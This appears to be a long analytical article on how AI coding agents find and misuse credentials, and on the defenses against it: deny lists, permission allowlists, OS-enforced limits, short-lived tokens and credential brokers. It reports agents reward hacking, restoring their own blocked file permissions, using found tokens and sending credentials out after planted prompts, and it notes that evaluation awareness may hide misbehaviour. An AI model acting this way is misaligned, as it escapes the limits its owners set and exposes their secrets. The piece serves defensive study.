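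Rates from training are even harder to compare with Siren's. During training, a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks, and its behaviour changes as it learns. A rate for a whole training run therefore mixes many versions of the model, including ones that nobody will ever release. Anthropic, for example, discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model had begun to find ways of earning rewards without doing the assigned work. Early versions of the model later searched running programs for credentials during internal use.

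The training tasks can also be faulty. In April, Anthropic stopped changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could obtain by cheating. An agent facing an impossible task has more reason to look for a way around it, so a high rate of rule-breaking in training might partly reflect faulty tasks.

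### Whether the models recognised the test

The newer models may have done better because they recognised that they were being tested. This is called evaluation awareness, and it has already made the UK AISI incident harder to interpret.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses figures from the Mythos 5.2 system card. Anthropic used an investigator with tools for examining a model's internal activity to review transcripts from a general audit of behaviour. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a substantive choice.

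Mythos 5.1 reached that score in 35% of transcripts, Opus 5.5 in 36% and Mythos 5.2 in 43%. Awareness rose by only one percentage point from Mythos 5.1 to Opus 5.5, while misaligned use in Siren fell from 12.7% to 1.6% or less.

A simple calculation can test whether awareness could explain such a fall. Suppose that a model never misuses anything when awareness influences it, and otherwise does so at a fixed rate:

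overall misaligned use = (1 − share influenced by awareness) × rate when not influenced

Mythos 5.1 had an overall misaligned use rate of 12.7% and an awareness share of 35%, which implies a rate of about 19.5% in runs that awareness did not influence. If Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 had the same underlying rate, their misaligned use would be about 12.5% and 11.1%, given their awareness shares. Their actual rates were far lower. Awareness alone would have to influence about 92% of runs to bring the rate down to 1.6%.

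This is evidence that awareness does not explain the whole improvement, but it rests on the large assumption that awareness shares from a general audit also apply to Siren's scenarios. A deliberately weakened sandbox with a convenient password beside it may be much easier to recognise as a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its safety assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. If the newer models recognised nearly all of Siren's scenarios, awareness could still account for most of the improvement.

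The newer models' frequent reaching outside the sandbox, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, is harder to interpret. A model that recognised a test of its respect for boundaries and wanted to pass would presumably stay inside. But a model that thinks nothing in the environment is real may see no harm in looking around, so evaluation awareness could raise the rate of reaching while lowering the rate of misaligned use.

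cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether awareness makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. A high awareness rate would matter much less if the model behaved the same way whether or not it thought it was in a test. Anthropic has a method that could help to measure this. In its work on Mythos Preview, Anthropic inhibited the internal activity that represents evaluation awareness. Running the same Siren scenarios with and without that change would give a more direct answer than comparing separate tests.

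### Whether training explains the improvement

Anthropic has not established why the newer models improved. 杨 reports that the company's researchers think training on examples of good behaviour and on practice tasks involving boundaries may have contributed, but that other factors remain unclear.

An experiment described by Anthropic suggests that training can strongly affect this behaviour. Its researchers trained a model of the same class as Opus on 80 environments where cheating could earn rewards. They then put it in simulated situations, based partly on the 2026 incidents, in which another language model made up the results of its commands. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other simulated systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly.

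The experiment shows that bad training environments can make a model more willing to leave its sandbox. It's reasonable to guess that better environments caused the improvement in Siren, but the experiment doesn't show that they did.

Even if training is the cause, the improvement might be narrow. A model trained on many tasks with weak sandboxes and tempting passwords could learn to leave such passwords alone without becoming more careful elsewhere. Testing the newer models on unfamiliar kinds of boundary would help show whether the improvement is general.

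### Comparable tests by other groups

No other developer appears to have published a test that gives agents routine work and a way outside their limits, and separately counts misaligned use of what they find. So it is unclear whether a 21% to 32% rate of reaching outside those limits is high or low compared with other companies' models.

The UK institute's July test is the closest independent comparison across companies. Mythos 5 did worst in both that test and Siren, but the rates aren't comparable because the agents in the July test had a capture-the-flag task and real internet access.

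Gui's experiment and Irregular's simulated office network were closer to ordinary work, but neither produced rates to compare with Siren's.

Running Siren's fixed scenarios on models from several companies would give a fairer comparison. The researchers would also need to adapt the scaffold to each model, since a model that struggles with unfamiliar tools might stay inside the sandbox only because it didn't find a way out.

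## Does exclusion by pattern keep up with more capable agents?

An exclusion list stays the same when its owner switches to a better model. If the shop owner wrote a list last year and still relies on it, this year's agent meets the same entries but may be much better at searching. This is the basis of an argument that pattern-based exclusion can't keep up:

1. A list covers only what its author foresaw.
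2. A more capable agent finds more of what the list leaves uncovered.
3. A fixed list therefore protects less over time.

The third step follows only if nothing else changes. Owners can improve their lists, and models can become less willing to use what they find, as the newer Claude models did in Siren.

### Denial by default and the nearest unblocked strategy

In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made the classic case against exclusion lists, recommending that a system deny access by default and list only the cases in which it allows access. People overlook things in a large system, and their omissions are easier to notice on a list of permitted places. If the shop owner leaves the images folder off that list, the agent can't finish its work and the owner soon hears about it. Nobody notices when a log is missing from a list of forbidden places, because everything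 still works.

That argument supports the first premise and applies to weak agents as much as strong ones. The link to capability comes from an idea of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains that if an AI searches for the best way to reach a goal and its designers forbid the way it finds, it will tend to settle on the most similar way that the ban doesn't cover. If the designers forbid that too, the problem can return when the AI becomes capable enough to consider more options. In Arbital's example, an AI with the goal of making people happy plans to give them heroin. After its designers forbid this, it plans to give them cocaine.

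The problem arises only when there are too many options for anyone to list. In noughts and crosses, a designer can check every square, so a ban can be complete. A new sandbox with 20 files is a little like that, but a laptop someone has used for five years is not. Arbital concludes that designers should give an AI approved strategies to choose from instead of banning bad ones, which is close to Saltzer and Schroeder's advice.

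Arbital's article is about an AI's goals, not its access to files. In its example, each ban changes those goals. An exclusion list keeps the agent's task the same but blocks access to some files, and the agent can respond by asking the owner for help.

Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, found deny lists for Claude Code in more than 24,000 public projects on GitHub. So for agents' access to computers, one commenter on the article was too optimistic in replying that the problem may rarely arise because adding bans one by one is so clearly hopeless that sensible people won't rely on it.

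### Risk as a product of three probabilities

A better search does not necessarily mean more misuse. One way to write the risk is:

risk of misuse = probability that an uncovered copy exists × probability that the agent finds it × probability that the agent uses it without permission

The second probability assumes that an uncovered copy exists, and the third assumes that the agent has found it. Suppose the shop owner has ten copies of the key and a 40% chance of having left at least one uncovered, as in the earlier calculation. The other figures here are invented. The newer agent is twice as likely as the older one to find an uncovered copy, and a tenth as likely to use it:

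| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| An uncovered copy exists | 40% | 40% |
| The agent finds it | 30% | 60% |
| The agent uses it without permission | 20% | 2% |
| **Finds a copy (first two multiplied)** | 12% | 24% |
| **Finds and misuses a copy (all three multiplied)** | 2.4% | 0.48% |

Misuse falls to a fifth of its old level, even though the exclusion list is the same and the newer agent searches better. But the newer agent finds a copy of the key twice as often, and each time the key may end up in a saved conversation where somebody else could get it.

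The number of misuses also depends on how many tasks an agent is given. Over 1,000 such tasks, the older agent would misuse a key about 24 times and the newer one about five times. If owners trusted the newer agent with ten times as many tasks, it would misuse a key about 48 times.

If an agent starts out finding 30% of the uncovered copies, better searching can multiply the risk by at most about 3.3, because the agent can't find more than 100% of them. Once it finds them all, the owner can rely only on the list's coverage and the agent's restraint.

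### How much real lists miss

Chen and Lin tested the first premise on 1,709 deny lists from public projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The lists block commands by their text, so a list meant to stop an agent from reading a settings file must cover every program that could read it. The researchers had a language model propose other programs that could do the same job, ran them in a sandbox and counted only those that worked.

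The study covered seven kinds of file operation, such as reading and deleting. Depending on the operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists meant to block it omitted at least one program that could perform it. The true rates could be higher, since the model may not have identified every such program. Some of the omitted programs were less well known. Others were versatile, and whoever wrote the lists probably left them off because agents need them for ordinary work.

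A list counted as incomplete if it had even one gap, so these rates don't measure how often an agent would find the gap. They also describe rules about commands, which are weaker than rules about files. If the operating system enforces a rule on a file, the rule doesn't have to name any programs, but it still doesn't protect copies the owner has forgotten.

In *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, Roy (2026), a researcher at the University of Iowa, wanted a coding agent to work on a fluid-flow simulation without reading certain confidential parts of it. Roy's list of program names started with 10 entries. Over five weeks of ordinary use, four revisions added 118, 13, 4 and 0 names, bringing the total to 145.

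The list was probably still incomplete, and it may have stopped growing only because ordinary work had stopped revealing gaps. Chen and Lin estimate that the average list would need 217 more programs to fully block file reading on a standard Linux installation. Roy also identified 15 ways the protected content could reach the agent, five of which were covered by neither the permission rules nor the sandbox. Roy tried only two of the 15, so most of that analysis rests on documentation and reasoning.

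### Whether more capable agents find more

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* supports the second premise with the company's own experience. According to the company, more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

Benchmark results point the same way, though less clearly than the raw scores suggest. Mythos Preview's perfect score on SandboxEscapeBench counts tasks solved at least once in five attempts, whereas the 56% that Marchand and colleagues report for Claude Opus 4.5 is a success rate per attempt. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, a 56% success rate per attempt would become about 98% by the five-attempt measure (1 − 0.44⁵). Marchand and colleagues also cite a longer trend on Cybench, where the best score rose from roughly 10%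 to 82% in about 18 months.

Both benchmarks measure skill at hard security tasks, but an agent may need very little skill to find a copy that the exclusion pattern doesn't cover. Thareja, Rynge and colleagues discovered this by accident in *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway* (2026). They were testing whether example files helped agents set up scientific analyses, so they made the examples unreadable in half of their trials. With the examples blocked, four open-weight models each attempted four tasks three times.

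The agents read the contents of the blocked files in 13 of the 48 trials. In nine of them, the agent restored its own permission to read the files, which it could do because the test software had set the block from the agent's user account. In the other four, it read copies that the researchers had not blocked. The agents had a reason to look, since their instructions told them to start from a template. None of the four models built these analyses as well as Claude Opus 5.5 did. If models at this level already find forgotten copies, better models can add less to the risk.

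### No study that changes only the model

A direct test of the third step would change only the model and keep the exclusion list, computer and scaffold the same. No published study appears to have done this. Thareja and colleagues gave four models the same block but don't report how many of the 13 cases involved each model.

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave several coding agents the same one-page file of rules. A filter, which Dhuri calls a gate, blocked and recorded forbidden requests from the agents to a simulated online service. The agents tried to cross a boundary in five of the 90 steps behind the gate, and the gate blocked every attempt. All five attempts came from OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. The study had too few runs to compare the agents reliably, and a larger sample would not have isolated the effect of the model because each agent had its own scaffold.

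The claim that a fixed list protects less over time is therefore an inference from the first two premises. The inference is reasonable for exposure, because an agent that searches better should find more of what is there. It is much weaker for misuse, which also depends on whether the agent refrains from misusing what it finds.

### Can restraint outpace skill?

Siren offers the best evidence that exclusion by pattern can keep up with more capable agents. By 杨's figures, the rate of misaligned use fell by a factor of at least 16 from Mythos 5 to the newer models. This is a larger drop than the one in the invented example.

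*FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents use only the privileges a task requires, reports less encouraging results. More capable models did not consistently do better, and all the model families failed much more often when a request was vague about its scope. The paper dates from May, before the newest models in Siren, so it can't rule out a recent improvement. But it covers several model families, while Siren's published results cover only Claude.

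Clear instructions can make agents more restrained. Without Dhuri's rules file, OpenCode used an access token that it had found in the project in all five runs of one test. With the file, no such token reached the service, although the gate had to block one attempt. Five runs are too few to establish the effect. With the file, Codex also passed fewer of Dhuri's hidden tests (67.7%, down from 99.0%), mainly because it obeyed a rule that clashed with the tasks. The other agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

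Restraint also offers little protection when the harmful request seems to come from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt that looked like routine set-up work. The prompt included a request to send cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. A model trained to stay within its user's wishes had no obvious reason to refuse. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have stopped the attack.

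### Can capable models keep the lists up to date?

As agents get better at finding gaps, they can also help owners close them. Chen and Lin's whole evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model use, or about 1.5 cents per list. Software can easily add 217 programs to a list, a tedious job for a person.

A commenter on *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a later post about Yudkowsky's idea, makes the related objection that people who patch today's AI systems know them well enough to write fairly general patches, so they don't need to ban one thing at a time. Chen and Lin's results suggest that this is not true of most people who write deny lists, though it may be true of developers.

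Gaps in the list are also easier to find than to close, because the agent needs some of the missing programs for useful work. Longer lists create other problems. Roy counted 64 refused commands over seven weeks. In 54 of them, several commands were chained together and only one broke a rule, but the scaffold refused the whole chain. Roy also points out that nobody can check such a long list by reading it. The last of the four revisions corrected the rules for 15 programs that the list had barred from a protected folder but not from a protected file. Roy now generates the rules from a single inventory, which prevents that kind of mismatch.

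A capable model could look for forgotten copies of a credential as well as for missing programs. The shop owner might ask an agent to search the computer for old copies of the publishing key, but the agent would then read every copy it found. Replacing the key first would be safer, because the search would then find only copies that no longer worked.

### Is most exposure accidental?

Agents often read credentials because the credentials are in files they open for ordinary reasons, as in Roleke's test. A short list of excluded patterns can prevent much of this. In an exercise in the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a single deny rule stops Claude Code's file tools from reading a fake secret, and also stops scripts from reading it once the sandbox is on.

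Deliberate attempts seem uncommon in ordinary work. Only four of Roy's 64 refusals were mainly about a protected file, though Roy considers this a minimum because of how the categories worked.

But patterns don't stop all accidents. In the study of agent skills, most careless leaks came through printed output, which a rule about file names doesn't affect. Rare cases can also cause most of the damage, as when the PocketOS agent deleted a company's live data using only one token.

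Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished between features that prevent mistakes and real protection, and warned against treating the former as security. An exclusion list helps prevent mistakes, so it is worth having even if it does nothing against a determined search.

### Allowing access only to listed places

If the shop owner followed Saltzer and Schroeder's advice, they would start by giving the agent no access, then add the website's folder and the web server's address. The software would refuse everything else, including a forgotten log. If the agent needed more, it would report the refusal and the owner would decide whether to allow it. This reduces the first probability in the product without anyone having to find the uncovered copies. It doesn't protect a key that someone has pasted into a file in the permitted folder.

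*AGENTCAP* (2026) tests a system that gives an agent only the permissions a task requires. In one scenario, the system granted four of eight available permissions, and the agent could still take every legitimate action. In another, it blocked all three malicious requests, which had gone through when the agent held every permission. The developers designed both scenarios, so the results show that the system can work, but not how often it would suit real tasks.

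Someone still has to decide what a task requires. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which presents a similar system, acknowledges that permissions can be so broad that they allow unwanted actions or so narrow that they block necessary ones. Its system can show each refusal to the user, who can then approve an exception. But people may not examine these requests carefully. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as the prompts multiplied. Approved exceptions could easily expand a list of permitted places until it protected very little.

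An approved destination can also let data leak out. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, has to contact Anthropic's service, so that address was on its approved list. Outside researchers showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could make Claude upload other files through the approved address to an attacker's account, even though the sandbox worked as designed. Anthropic responded by accepting only requests that carry the session's own token. In October 2026, the security company AIR reported that a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a widely used tool for isolating agents' code, could also let data leave through an approved destination. AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw (Smalley, 2026, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*).

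### Limits enforced by the operating system

A list of permitted or forbidden places protects more if the operating system enforces it. The owner attaches the limit to a user account, a folder or a file, and the kernel applies it to every program the agent starts. The owner has to set the limit from an account that the agent doesn't control, or the agent may be able to remove it.

Thareja and colleagues repeated their experiment, this time using an administrator's account to block the example files and closing every copy they knew of. They confirmed that the block worked before each run. Agents tried to open the files in all 48 trials, and every attempt failed. The stronger block also corrected the experiment's result. Under the earlier, leaky block, the agents had built significantly worse analyses, which suggested that the examples helped, but this difference disappeared when the block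 held.

The operating system can't always keep an agent from reading confidential files while letting the programs it runs read them. In Roy's project, the agent has to run the compiler, which turns source code into a working program, and the compiler has to read the confidential files. Both run under the same account, and the available controls can't restrict access by program or purpose. The shop owner has the same problem with the publishing program and its key.

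Stronger isolation has practical drawbacks too. Anthropic originally ran all of Cowork inside a virtual machine, but if the machine failed to start, users couldn't use the product. The company later moved the agent's loop outside the machine and left only code execution inside. The virtual machine also hid the agent's activity from the security software that companies use to monitor their computers. Administrators can retrieve records afterwards, but they can't use that software to watch the agent as it works.

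### Short-lived and narrow credentials

An owner can also make a credential less useful to whoever finds it by having a separate service issue a token at the start of each task. The token works only for that task and expires soon afterwards. For the shop, it might allow changes to existing pages for one hour, so an agent that found it in a log the next day could not use it. This makes a copy less likely to work when an agent finds it, though copies are just as likely to exist and be found.

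*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent should not choose its own permissions, because an attacker might manipulate it into asking for too much. In its system, a classifier outside the agent predicts the necessary permissions from the task description before work begins. The classifier could still be wrong, which might leave the agent unable to finish the task or give it access it doesn't need. Anthropic uses a simpler version in Cowork. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, which receives a token with reduced permissions for each session. That token can stop working without affecting the user's own login.

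Short-lived tokens do not stop an agent that acts immediately. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so a token that expired after an hour would still have allowed it. A token that could only manage web addresses would have prevented it, but some services offer only a few broad kinds of permission, so a token that narrow is not always available.

### Credential brokers

A credential broker goes further by keeping the credential away from the agent, so the agent can't display or copy it. The shop owner gives the publishing key to a separate service, which runs where the agent can't inspect it. To publish a page, the agent sends the broker the page and the name of the web server. The broker checks that the request is allowed, adds the key, sends the request and returns the server's answer without the key.

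Kenney and colleagues evaluated a broker of this kind, Corvic Security Vault, on 27 September 2026. They work for the company that makes it, and they ran the tests on its production system. They ran two experiments, each with access to one outside service, GitHub in one and a database of economic statistics in the other. They wrote down the expected result of every probe in advance. Most probes checked whether the credential was visible inside the sandbox or went out with requests to unrelated services. Another checked that an authorised request to GitHub succeeded, since a sandbox with no working connection would also have leaked nothing.

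All 16 probes gave the expected result. A program in the sandbox logged in to GitHub without holding the credential, and the team found no trace of the credential in the sandbox or in the replies from the unrelated services. But the connection to the economic database failed because the vault's settings put the key in the wrong part of the request. The failure exposed nothing, and the security score was still perfect because the team scored whether a connection worked separately from whether it was secure.

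The evaluation is a sensible but small check of the basic design. The team chose the 16 probes and says they can't support an estimate of how often the vault would fail. No agent searched for the credential. The probes covered a fixed set of places, so, like an exclusion list, they could miss a copy that the team hadn't anticipated. Kenney and colleagues suggest testing the vault next with an established benchmark of prompt injection, the use of hidden instructions to manipulate an agent.

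They also scored several threats out of 25, before and after adding the vault. The score for a user pasting a key into a conversation fell from 25 to 4. The score for a connection with too much authority fell only from 20 to 15, because an agent can ask a broker to do anything the credential allows. If the publishing key could also delete the website, the shop's agent could ask the broker to delete it without ever seeing the key. These scores are the team's own judgements, but the small drop for excessive authority is more believable because reporting it runs against their commercial interest.

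Brokers can protect credentials much more easily than source code. Roy considered a broker that would compile the confidential simulation code under a separate account and return only the results. But the compiler's error messages quote the lines they refer to, so a useful reply would reveal parts of the protected files. A reply of only "passed" or "failed" would keep them secret, but the agent would no longer know what to fix. Credentials are easier because the reply doesn't have to contain them. The shop's agent needs to know only whether the new opening hours are online and, if they aren't, what error the server returned.
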